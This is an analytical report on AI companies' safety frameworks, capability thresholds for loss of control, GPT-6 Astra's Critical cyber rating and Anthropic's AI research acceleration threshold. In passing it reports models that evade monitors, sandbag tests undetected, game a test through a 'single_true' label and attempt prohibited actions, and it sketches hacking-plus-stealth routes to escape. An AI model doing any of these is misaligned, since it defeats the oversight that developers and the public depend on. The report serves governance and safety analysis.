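Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which governs Google DeepMind's models, is a typical example. Staff begin with a path to harm, such as a model that gets around the monitoring on its developer's computers and then tampers with the training of the next model. They work out the smallest set of abilities that would be enough for that path and set the threshold there, which Google calls a Critical Capability Level. They then choose tests of those abilities, called "early warning evaluations", and set an alert threshold below the critical level. They also attach safeguards, such as protecting the model's files from theft and limiting what the model may do in use.

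The alert threshold has to be low enough that no model passes the critical level between one full assessment and the next. If scores on a test rose by four points a month and Google ran a full assessment every three months, the alert threshold would need to be at least 12 points below the critical level. Google says it may test more often or adjust the alert threshold if models improve too fast for this buffer. After an alert, staff first judge how close the model is to the critical level. If they think it is still far away, they may reset the alert threshold instead of adding new safeguards.

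### Three companies' thresholds for loss of control

Google has a lower tier for stealth and a higher one for AI research. The lower tier, a "Tracked Capability Level", is new in version 3.1 of the framework. A model reaches this tier when it can discover and use details of its own deployment, and get around basic oversight, well enough that Google "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control" without further safeguards. The higher tier has two critical levels. A model reaches one when its use has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past, and the other when it can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at about the same cost.

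OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has "High" and "Critical" levels for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement, but none for evading control. In its April 2025 revision, OpenAI put concealing abilities, evading safeguards, self-replication and preventing shutdown into new "research" categories, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). Self-improvement is therefore the closest capability with a threshold. According to *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a critique posted on an online forum, a model can reach the Critical level by acting as a superhuman research scientist or by bringing about a "generational" improvement in models five times as fast as before, for several months. Anthropic's comparable threshold uses a factor of two. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework,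 according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), but it still used the Critical level when it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

The second version of Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* starts from catastrophic outcomes in three areas, including loss of control. Staff write scenarios that could lead to each outcome and list the abilities that would make each scenario possible. The threshold depends on how far a model would "substantially contribute" to carrying out one of these scenarios.

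| | Google, version 3.1 | OpenAI, April 2025 version | Meta, version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Enough stealth and awareness of its situation to threaten human control; two higher levels for AI research | A superhuman AI researcher, or fivefold faster progress for several months | A substantial contribution to a scenario that could end in catastrophe |
| Evidence | Early warning tests, expert judgment, and Google's record of how much AI speeds up its own research | Benchmarks, including bugs from OpenAI's own experiments | Automated and human tests, which Meta chooses according to the model's abilities |
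| Who decides | An internal "governance function" | Leadership, advised by a Safety Advisory Group and overseen by a board committee | The Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk |
| What follows | Periodic risk reviews at the lower level; stronger security and a written argument for safety at the higher ones | Safeguards before release at High, and during development too at Critical | Tested safeguards before release, and a published report |

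Suppose a model is very good at hiding from monitors but mediocre at research. It would reach Google's lower tier but not OpenAI's self-improvement levels. At Meta, the result would depend on whether anyone had written a scenario in which hiding leads to catastrophe.

Google's stealth entry matches the danger most closely, but it requires less of the company than the critical levels do. Google can accept the risk without showing that its safeguards work if it judges that the model is "very unlikely" to have the tendencies that would make it dangerous. Tests for these tendencies are too weak to support much confidence in that judgment, particularly for a model that has just shown it can get around oversight.

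### OpenAI's "Critical" cyber rating

In 2026 a model reached one of OpenAI's Critical levels for the first time. The level was for cyberattacks. A model reaches it if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from start to finish, given only a broad goal.

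On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out this level for Astra, a model still in development. Without waiting for proof, it paused internal work with Astra that did not meet new security requirements and extended monitoring to every use of the model as an agent, including in training and testing.

The strongest evidence came from attacks on real software. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), experts gave the model a goal, the software's source code and standard tools, then supervised it without offering any ideas. After 29 hours, it had a working attack on a widely used web browser. The experts then found that this copy lacked some of the usual protections, so they asked the model to adapt its attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. In a separate test, the model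 started from an ordinary user's account and gained full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

Evidence from outside OpenAI was less clear. OpenAI had asked Irregular, a security company, to test the model. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 63% of easy challenges involving real software and hardware, 39% of hard ones and none in the top "Elite" class. OpenAI's system card adds that Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

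It is debatable whether this met the wording. A browser and an operating system are both critical, but two systems are hardly "many", and Irregular's result casts doubt on "hardened". A strict reader could have kept the model at High. OpenAI instead rated it Critical on 1 September (*Path to Astra*, 2026). This was the right way to resolve the doubt, because a few weeks of testing may not reveal everything a model can do.

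Results published in December supported the rating. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. These results are closer to the second condition, an attack carried out from start to finish. However, Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start.

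The rating obliged OpenAI to reduce the risk of severe harm "sufficiently" during development as well as before release. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post about the 2025 revision, had noted that the company had not yet specified how it would respond to Critical capabilities. OpenAI therefore had to work out many of the details in the weeks when it needed them. It encrypted saved copies of the model, tightened network isolation and required Astra to pass alignment tests before staff could use it widely. For the public release, it trained the model to refuse more requests for help with attacks, restricted advanced security work to vetted users, and added monitoring that can stop the model when it appears to act without authorisation.

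OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning and two days after announcing the rating. It released GPT-6.2 Astra in November with the same rating. This framework allows the company to release a model that reaches the highest level if its leaders decide that the safeguards are good enough.

### What separate thresholds do well

The Critical cyber level describes the feared event, which an index score does not, so people who know nothing about benchmarks can argue about whether it is bad enough to justify safeguards. Google also explains how much security each capability level needs, using a scale from the research organisation RAND. It recommends moderate security for a model that greatly assists cyberattacks, because defenders could use AI too, but security two levels higher for a model that automates AI research, because a thief could use it to reach far more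 dangerous abilities quickly.

Separate thresholds also show when a model is more capable in one area than in others. GPT-6 Astra reached Critical for cyberattacks but stayed below the provisional threshold on every test OpenAI used for Critical biological capability. For example, it scored 0.40 on a test of predicting how mutations affect a protein, where the threshold was 0.60. It also fixed 32 of 41 bugs from OpenAI's research, below the level OpenAI associates with High self-improvement capability. A trigger based on overall capability would have had to treat these three areas alike.

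Because the rating was specific to hacking, OpenAI could aim its restrictions there and leave most other uses alone. It could also make exceptions for defenders. On tasks that required showing that a security flaw was exploitable, Astra completed 2.4% for ordinary users and 92% for vetted ones. If the rating had covered only overall capability, the company would not have known which requests to restrict.

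### Vague wording and wide discretion

The same descriptive wording makes a threshold hard to apply, because "many", "substantially" and "basic oversight" have no agreed measure. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* criticizes OpenAI for never defining a "generational improvement". The paper proposes halting development when an independent body finds that a model's 50% time horizon has passed two months, or 334 working hours. Models would reach that level around October 2027 if time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months.

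That would be easier to check, but it would bring back the weakness of a headline number, since AI could reach a two-month horizon well before or after it could improve itself. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has instead tried using a fixed benchmark score as a threshold. This removes the vagueness only if the benchmark measures the danger.

Developers also keep a lot of discretion over what happens next. OpenAI's leaders can reject the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations. At Meta, the official who runs the risk assessment reports to the executive who approves releases. Google can count weaker safeguards on rivals' models as a reason to accept more risk of misuse. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI might release a model with "critical risk" if a competitor had released a similar one. If every company reasons this way, the first to release a model carelessly leads the others to lower their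 standards.

Comparing a model with rivals' models makes some sense for misuse but much less for loss of control. A criminal who can already get help elsewhere gains little from another model, whereas a second model that escapes oversight is an additional danger. Google's framework partly reflects this difference. It leaves rivals' models out of the factors for judging safeguards against misalignment, though it still allows the comparison when deciding how well to protect a model's files.

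### The cost of many tests

Each capability needs its own tests. For GPT-6 Astra, the system card describes six automated cyber tests, two expert-led attacks, three sets of challenges from Irregular and five tests of self-improvement, in addition to the biology tests. Some of these tests were already becoming less useful. The model scored 100% on ExploitBench, which involves turning known flaws into working attacks. But in one task it failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then used a different published flaw from memory. OpenAI concluded that memory might have inflated the score and built a new test from flaws disclosed after the model's training data ended.

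OpenAI retired three older cyber tests and two biology tests. In one of the biology tests, models had to find which of five proteins would bind to a target, without being told how many would. Some early versions of Astra used a label in the test software containing the words "single_true" to work out that only one would bind.

More tests also mean more chances of a false alarm. If each of 16 tests had a 3% chance of wrongly flagging a safe model as dangerous, and the errors were independent, at least one test would give a false alarm 39% of the time (1 − 0.97¹⁶). A rule that required safeguards after any single failure would produce many false alarms, so developers use judgment to weigh the results together.

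### Dangers between the entries

According to The Decoder, OpenAI sets thresholds for a danger only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi) objects in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that the framework applies only to specific, named and measurable things that might go wrong. Requiring a danger to be measurable is especially awkward for loss of control, because a model that is good at concealing its abilities will also be hard to measure.

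GPT-6 Astra shows how this can happen. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that when researchers told the model to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected, and could sometimes evade internal monitors while carrying out sabotage. These abilities bear directly on loss of control, yet OpenAI's framework has no High or Critical level for them. OpenAI did add monitoring for misaligned behaviour, partly because the Critical cyber rating required protection against the model's own unauthorised actions. A model equally good at evasion but poor at hacking would not have triggered that requirement.

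Separate thresholds also do not account for abilities that strengthen one another, according to *The Loss of Control Playbook*, the November 2025 report by Stix and colleagues. A model with moderate hacking skill might reach the records its monitors rely on, and moderate stealth might let it change them slowly enough to escape notice. With some research ability, it could also build tools that improved both skills. Staff who checked each skill alone would find none above its threshold.

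Suppose a company sets thresholds of 70 for hacking, stealth and research. A model that scores 72, 20 and 20 would require safeguards, while one that scores 65 on all three would not. If the danger grows with the product of the scores, the second model is about nine and a half times as dangerous. Lowering every threshold to 60 would trigger safeguards for the second model, but it would also cause more false alarms from models that are strong in only one capability.

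Google's stealth entry addresses a small part of this problem because it combines stealth with situational awareness. Meta's scenarios could go further because a scenario can involve any number of abilities. They are also the hardest of the three designs for outsiders to check, because experts may reasonably disagree about whether a model would contribute "substantially" to a catastrophe that has never happened. Deciding how early to act when a threat requires several abilities together is a separate calculation.

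### Why developers keep judgment in the process

Google says its assessments will often be partly subjective because the science of measuring AI risk is still developing. It also leaves some safeguards undecided until a model reaches a threshold, because it cannot always foresee which ones will suit models more capable than today's best. Meta gives a similar reason for having no fixed set of tests.

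Astra's results support them. A mechanical rule based on ExploitBench would have relied on a score that memory had probably inflated. A rule that required Irregular to break into a fully hardened target would have left the model at High. OpenAI's experts could notice that protections were missing from the first browser test and rerun it, which a formula would not have done.

These are good reasons for letting experts interpret evidence about a model's abilities, but weaker reasons for letting the company that profits from a release decide how much risk other people should bear. A regulator could move some of the expert judgment outside the company, for example by having an independent panel decide whether a model has reached a threshold and whether the safeguards are adequate. OpenAI's leaders made both decisions about GPT-6 Astra, though outsiders contributed. Irregular tested the model's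 hacking ability, and four private organisations tried to get around its safeguards before release and found no weakness that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one.

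## Using the speed of progress as the trigger

One of Anthropic's thresholds depends on how fast its models improve. The company worries that AI able to speed up AI research would bring forward the other dangers in its policy, leaving less time to prepare for each. For example, a security project that takes nine months will finish in time if the dangerous model is twelve months away. If progress doubles in speed, the model arrives in six months and the project is three months late. In November 2026, Anthropic decided it had met this threshold. The main public evidence was a single number, the slope of a capability index.

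### Two routes to the threshold

The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives two ways to meet the threshold for automated AI research. One is for Anthropic's models to be able to do the work of all its research scientists and research engineers, at a cost within a factor of five of theirs.

On the acceleration route, Anthropic must "observe or expect" AI capabilities improving at double the baseline rate. It must compare the pace with two baselines: what it would expect without significant help from AI, and the fastest pace it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. It must also be plausible that a substantial part of the doubling comes from automation rather than more staff or computing power, so that progress would probably speed up further if the trend continued.

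Doubling means one year brings as much progress as two years would at the baseline rate. In Anthropic's example, training compute and the efficiency of algorithms each triple in a normal year, so models' effective scale grows ninefold. At double the pace, it would grow 81-fold in a year.

The acceleration route matters because AI could greatly speed up research before it could replace researchers. In May, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's February risk report for missing this possibility and found that the report's conclusion about automated research lacked adequate support, partly because it relied on a small staff survey. Anthropic had updated the threshold by its next report, in August.

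### Turning index scores into a rate

Anthropic scores its models on AECI, an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The slope of the scores over time is the rate of progress, and dividing the recent slope by the earlier one gives the acceleration. If scores rose by 12 points a year until October 2025 and by 23 points in the following year, progress became 1.9 times as fast, provided that a point represents the same amount of progress anywhere on the scale.

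The result also depends on unreleased models. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that METR could place these on the same timeline as public models by using the date when most Anthropic employees got access. Adding recent internal models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). With public models alone, an analyst could still argue that capability had jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and that the underlying pace had not changed. A regulator that watched only product releases would have had weaker evidence than Anthropic did.

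METR's figures for Anthropic vary with the method:

| Calculation | Pace compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| A leading indicator in Anthropic's private August report | 1.97 times |
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI, other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | about 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

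The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The wider range of 1.1 to 2.9 comes largely from different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, and Brinsa reports that most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's two possible explanations for the 1.4. Benchmarks may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, or Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

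### From "less than a factor of 2" to a threshold met

Anthropic's August risk report covered its models as of 15 July. In the public version, the company wrote that leading indicators pointed to acceleration "by less than a factor of 2" (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). SiliconANGLE quotes Anthropic's admission that it was "less confident in this assessment" than before. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* adds that the company's clearest tests had become too easy to measure further gains.

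The private version was less reassuring, with a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR read the private version, calculated 1.97 from it, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better.

Anthropic made its next statements in documents for investors, because it was preparing to sell shares to the public. In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, it warned that it might not recognise a significant acceleration "until after it has occurred". Zinner compared this version with two later ones. On 2 November, Anthropic added that it had missed such an acceleration before, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

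METR published two documents on 5 November. One of them, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe but considered it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold". Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models had not.

The other document was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over eleven weeks, METR staff held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use. They did not test the unreleased models. Most of the staff concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence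 we found most informative for these conclusions".

Four days later, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 and wrote in the system card that the model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". METR (2026) had tested the model in September and found a substantial improvement on tasks whose results are easy to check, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. Anthropic also believed that the model was not close to replacing its researchers.

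Then, on 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. It based this on its general pace of progress and its expectations for later models, not on what it had seen in current ones. It also deleted a sentence saying that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

These statements are compatible, because a company can expect its progress to double without believing that any of its current models can replace its staff. But anyone who read only the system card could easily have thought that the trigger had not fired.

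### Twice as fast as what?

METR's comparison period, March 2024 to October 2025, included a fairly slow stretch for Anthropic, which may make the later increase look larger. In the invented example, raising the baseline from 12 points a year to 14 would reduce the acceleration from 1.9 to 1.6.

Anthropic's policy is stricter on this point because its baseline must be the fastest extended pace achieved without significant help from AI. But somebody has to decide when that help became significant. In August, Anthropic was fairly confident that its 2025 speed-up had come from causes other than AI. If so, and if the faster pace lasted for three generations of models, it belongs in the baseline, and doubling it would require faster progress than doubling METR's average for the whole period.

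The length of the baseline matters even if progress speeds up smoothly. Suppose the pace rises steadily by 50% a year. The latest year is 1.7 times as fast as the average of the 19 months before it, but 2.1 times as fast as the average of the three years before it. Progress would therefore meet the threshold only with the longer baseline. When Epoch AI looked for acceleration across the industry, it compared seven kinds of trend, including a straight line, a line with a single bend and several smooth curves. A developer should make the same comparison before relying on a ratio between two periods, and should fix the dates of the baseline in advance.

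### How much of the speed-up comes from AI?

METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation for the acceleration. It thought factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, but subjectively estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. Anthropic's own staff had no consensus on the question.

The estimate greatly affects the comparison with progress without AI. If Anthropic is moving at 1.9 times the old rate and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, then without AI it would be moving at 1.18 times the old rate. Its actual pace is about 1.6 times that. With the same AI share, the pace would have to reach about 2.7 times the old rate before AI had doubled it, so by this calculation METR's central figures for October fall short of the threshold.

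By contrast, Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by early November, because progress had roughly doubled and AI was probably the main reason it was still so fast. She did not take part in her METR colleagues' assessment or see the redacted material.

She also argues that a doubling is a bigger change than it sounds. AI capability depends on both training compute and better algorithms, and AI has mainly sped up the work on algorithms. In Anthropic's example, if compute still triples in a year, algorithms must become 27 times as efficient to reach 81-fold growth, which is three years of ordinary algorithmic progress in one year. Cotra uses a range of two to three times the old speed.

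Better algorithms, in turn, depend on both researchers' work and the computing power they have for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, in a formula where

speed of algorithmic progress = √(research labour × computing power for experiments).

With computing power unchanged, tripling the speed of progress takes nine times as much labour, and doubling it takes four times as much. Ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra raises her estimate of the labour needed to about tenfold. She compares this to giving each researcher ten days of work for every day that passes outside. If each generation of models raises the figure further, a simple extrapolation reaches superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) within a year.

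The same formula can support the case for a slower pace. If half of normal progress comes from compute and half from algorithms, doubling researchers' speed increases the overall pace of progress by only about 20%, and quadrupling it increases the pace by 50%. So the disagreement is largely about how much faster researchers really work.

| Evidence on how much faster researchers work | Estimate |
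|---|---|
| Informal staff polls at Anthropic, October 2026 | about 12 times |
| Cotra's calculation from the doubled pace | about 10 times |
| Kwa's calculation from the amount of code written | more than 2 times |

For the last of these, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, started from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions. The polls are weaker evidence because staff voted with emoji reactions in the company's chat system, and because a researcher who sets up an experiment in an afternoon may still have to wait for the training run. In April, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* judged even a fourfold gain very unlikely. Mowshowitz reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected overall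 progress to speed up by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

METR measured acceleration well above that forecast, so Cotra's reading deserves more weight than it would have in the spring. It still relies on a disputed baseline and on benchmark tasks with clear answers, so the public measurements do not establish that AI had doubled Anthropic's pace by October. But declaring the threshold met was the right decision, because the policy does not require proof that the pace had already doubled. Anthropic saw a pace near double the old one and expected more, and Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

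### Late, close and mostly hidden

A year at 1.97 times the baseline pace falls short of a doubling by eleven days' worth of baseline progress, a difference too small for any index to measure. Treating METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 as a bell curve on a logarithmic scale gives about a 56% chance that Anthropic's pace had more than doubled on this measure. Centring a curve of the same width on METR's estimate of 1.9 lowers the chance to about 37%. A developer that weighs the cost of safeguards against expected damage may need to act at a far lower probability, such as the 4% in the earlier example with a possible loss of $100 billion. "Less than a factor of 2" was therefore a poor basis for deciding whether to prepare, although it was a defensible summary of the central estimate.

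A better rule would state the probability at which safeguards apply, and it could have more than one step. Anthropic notes in its policy that it may make sense to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with lighter requirements. For example, if outside review had started at 1.5 times the baseline, a difference in the second decimal place would have mattered little.

The evidence also arrives late. Measuring a slope requires scores from several models, and the research behind those models is over before anyone can test them. In its filing, Anthropic acknowledged that much of its evidence "is derived from lagging indicators". Its announcement that it had met the threshold came 118 days after the date in July by which METR thinks it may have crossed it. At double speed, 118 days is enough for almost eight months of progress at the ordinary rate.

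Letting a company act on expectations reduces the delay, but outsiders then have to judge its forecasts. METR lists "forecasts of metrics for future models" among the material it could not discuss because of Anthropic's redactions. Anthropic also did not tell investors which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when.

Anthropic said it redacted confidential details so that they wouldn't help its rivals speed up. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for the policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Anthropic's concern is serious, because publishing methods for faster research could worsen the danger that the threshold is meant to detect. But it is a reason to withhold the details from rivals, not from a regulator that must keep them confidential. METR could tell readers where a redaction affected its conclusions,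 but it wrote that they had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena the full report.

### What the threshold set in motion

Under its policy, Anthropic plans to fund ambitious research at this threshold on security against the best-resourced attackers. It also plans to log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for security threats and for suspicious behaviour by staff or AI systems. It will systematically test its models' tendencies and attack its own safeguards, with the aim of finding more weaknesses than the outsiders it pays to look for them. It will cover all this work in risk reports and have at least one outside expert body review them.

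None of these measures requires Anthropic to pause development. GovAI explains that in earlier versions of the policy, the company committed to pausing if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. The current version puts the most demanding measures in a separate list of recommendations for the whole industry. At this threshold, they include security that would withstand attackers backed by leading states, and controls on insiders that bind even the chief executive. Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally", because a developer that paused alone might only let less careful rivals set the pace.

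The November decision also leaves it unclear whether the rule on outside review applies. Anthropic must obtain a full review when a heavily redacted risk report covers a "highly capable" model, which the policy defines as one that crosses the threshold for automated research. But the company met the threshold through its expected rate of progress, while maintaining that its newest released model had not crossed it. Tying the review to the company's decision that it has met the threshold, instead of to a particular model, would make clear that the rule applies.

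On 30 November, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic would voluntarily take steps beyond those in its policy. The steps include a 14-day wait after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on improving future models. According to Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026), the company also moved the main training run of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to strengthen security first.

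Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that developers need to slow down enough to get through this period safely. He rejects a pause as both infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes that companies can build AI safely. He proposes a law with five elements:

- risk assessments
- testing and auditing
- outside evaluators who work inside AI companies
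- speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without people
- measures to pace frontier development more generally

Parekh (2026) notes in *AI* that the legal waiting period would be 60 to 90 days. Anthropic's own version is less than a quarter as long.

A fixed wait is easier to apply than a threshold on speed because nobody has to agree on a baseline or prove that progress has doubled. Someone still has to decide which models advance the frontier, but that is an easier question. The wait also guarantees evaluators time to test a new model before it can influence its successors.

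Critics doubt that the wait would slow progress much. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) tested it using a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario. A 14-day wait delayed superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126, because researchers keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly weaker. Amodei argued in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. If the delay kept growing in proportion to the wait, gaining one year would require a wait of almost six months after every new AI model.

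In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) calls the 14-day offer wholly inadequate and wants development to stop. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) welcomes the essay as a step in the right direction but thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The United States' lead over China is not that long, so Lifland favours pausing AI research as soon as possible and using the time to negotiate an international agreement. If talks failed and China was determined to race ahead, he would resume development as slowly as the competition allowed.

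## Setting thresholds early enough when danger needs several capabilities

A waiting period gives a developer more time, but the developer still has to estimate when a danger will arrive. Many loss-of-control scenarios require several abilities at once, so the danger arrives only when a model gains the last of them. Averaging the forecasts for the separate abilities will therefore give the wrong date.

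### The last ability sets the date

Suppose an operation requires breaking into protected systems, working for a long time without help and avoiding notice, and suppose each ability has a 70% chance of arriving by the end of 2027. The chance that all three arrive by then depends on how closely their arrivals are linked.

| Link between the arrivals | Chance that all three have arrived |
|---|---|
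| No two abilities are ever missing together | 10% |
| Independent | 34% |
| Arrival dates have a correlation of 0.73 | 54% |
| All three always arrive together | 70% |

The independent case is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7. In the first row, each ability is missing 30% of the time and no two are ever missing at once, so at least one is missing 90% of the time. The third row assumes that arrival dates follow a bell curve and uses the median correlation that Epoch AI found between benchmark rankings. That correlation is only a stand-in, because nobody has measured how closely the arrival dates of dangerous abilities are related.

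The three capabilities are probably positively correlated, because faster general progress, like that of the past two years, brings most abilities forward together. A planner who simply multiplies the three probabilities will therefore probably underestimate the risk.

The same reasoning applies to dates. Suppose each of three abilities has an even chance of arriving by January 2028, with a standard deviation of 12 months. The date by which there is an even chance that all three have arrived is about ten months later if their arrival dates are independent, and about five months later if the dates have a correlation of 0.73.

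In practice, one ability usually lags behind the others. Suppose an AI model has a 95% chance of being able to break in, a 90% chance of being able to carry out long operations and a 40% chance of being able to avoid notice. The chance that it has all three abilities is at most 40%, and 34% if they are independent, even though the three chances average 75%. Better forecasts of the first two abilities would hardly change this estimate, so the developer should focus on forecasting the third.

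### More routes, and help from outside

A danger with several routes arrives when the first route is complete. Two routes that each have a 34% chance, and have nothing in common, give a total of 57%. Real routes usually share abilities, though. If a model must avoid notice and work for a long time, but can get in either by hacking or by persuading an employee, the chance is

0.7 × 0.7 × (1 − 0.3 × 0.3) = 45%.

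Adding more ways in could not raise this probability above 49%, the chance of having both shared abilities. An ability that every route requires is the best one to watch, because a threshold on it covers every route, including those that use ways in nobody has thought of.

People and tools can also supply a missing ability. If a model without stealth has an even chance of getting it from a person or software, the chance that it has stealth by either means rises from 70% to 85%, and the single route's total rises from 34% to 42%. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that a narrow ability can matter a great deal if it works through a powerful interface. A developer should therefore test a model with the tools and helpers it will have in use.

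Thresholds should also account for what a system can access. Stix and colleagues describe a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have, or could get, enough capability, resources and permissions to cause loss of control. It then takes only a catalyst, such as misaligned goals or an ordinary malfunction. Because researchers understand the role of capabilities poorly, their report concentrates on limiting what a system can access and what it is permitted to do.

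Experiments support treating opportunity as a separate condition. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) splits the chance of an escape into the chance that an agent tries something forbidden and the chance that its surroundings let the attempt succeed. In one study the paper reviews, agents attempted prohibited actions in 82% of runs and carried them out in 41%, so about half of the runs with an attempt ended with the action blocked. In another, loss of control occurred in 55% of runs when agents had both weakened constraints and an opportunity to break them, and in at most 10% when either or both conditions were missing.

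### Three ways to forecast the abilities

The simplest forecast extends a headline trend. Such forecasts have had mixed but not bad results recently. Cotra forecast 24 hours for the end of 2026, but soon raised that to a guess of over 100. METR's November figure of about 40 hours is between the two, 0.7 doublings above the first and 1.3 below the second. That figure is for a model released in September, so newer models may already be closer to 100.

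Cotra also gives a reason the trend might stop being informative. People can split a month-long project into pieces far more easily than a one-hour repair, so once agents can reliably do 80-hour tasks, teams of them might make progress on projects of almost any size, with some agents managing and others doing the work. How well agents coordinate would then matter more than another doubling of the horizon, and a test of single agents would not measure coordination.

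A second method forecasts each ability separately, as a joint forecast requires. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues did this for three tests of AI agents in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025). They first projected the best models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, a site where users choose between two models' answers, and then used an S-shaped curve to convert those ratings into test scores. In the ranges below, the lower score assumes simple software around the model and the higher score assumes the best available software.

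| Test | Forecast for January 2026 | Expected date of a very strong score | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 54% to 87% | March 2026 | October 2025 to September 2027 |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 55% to 66% | December 2026 | April 2026 to April 2029 |
| RE-Bench (AI research engineering) | 0.73, where 1 is expert level | December 2026 | August 2025 to May 2033 |

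If a danger required very strong scores on both Cybench and RE-Bench, December 2026 would be the wrong date to plan for. Assuming each score had a 50% chance of being reached by then, the chance of reaching both was 25% if the two were independent, and could not exceed 50%. The forecast range for RE-Bench is nearly eight years wide, so it would account for most of the uncertainty in any joint forecast.

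When Pimpale and colleagues tested their methods on past data, forecasts that used an intermediate measure of general capability were typically off by 8 to 10 percentage points, compared with about 12 for forecasts made directly from release dates. Some of those tests covered only two months. Their real forecast for SWE-bench Verified did reasonably well over almost a year. Anthropic reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, which was among the highest scores before the target date and about six points below the upper forecast. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that the forecast might be too conservative.

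Elicitation affected the forecast more than the choice of method did. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% on SWE-bench Verified with the paper's simple software and 62% with the best public software. Using only the simple software moved the forecast date for a score of 90% from March 2026 to January 2028. A developer that tests its models carelessly could therefore expect a danger almost two years too late.

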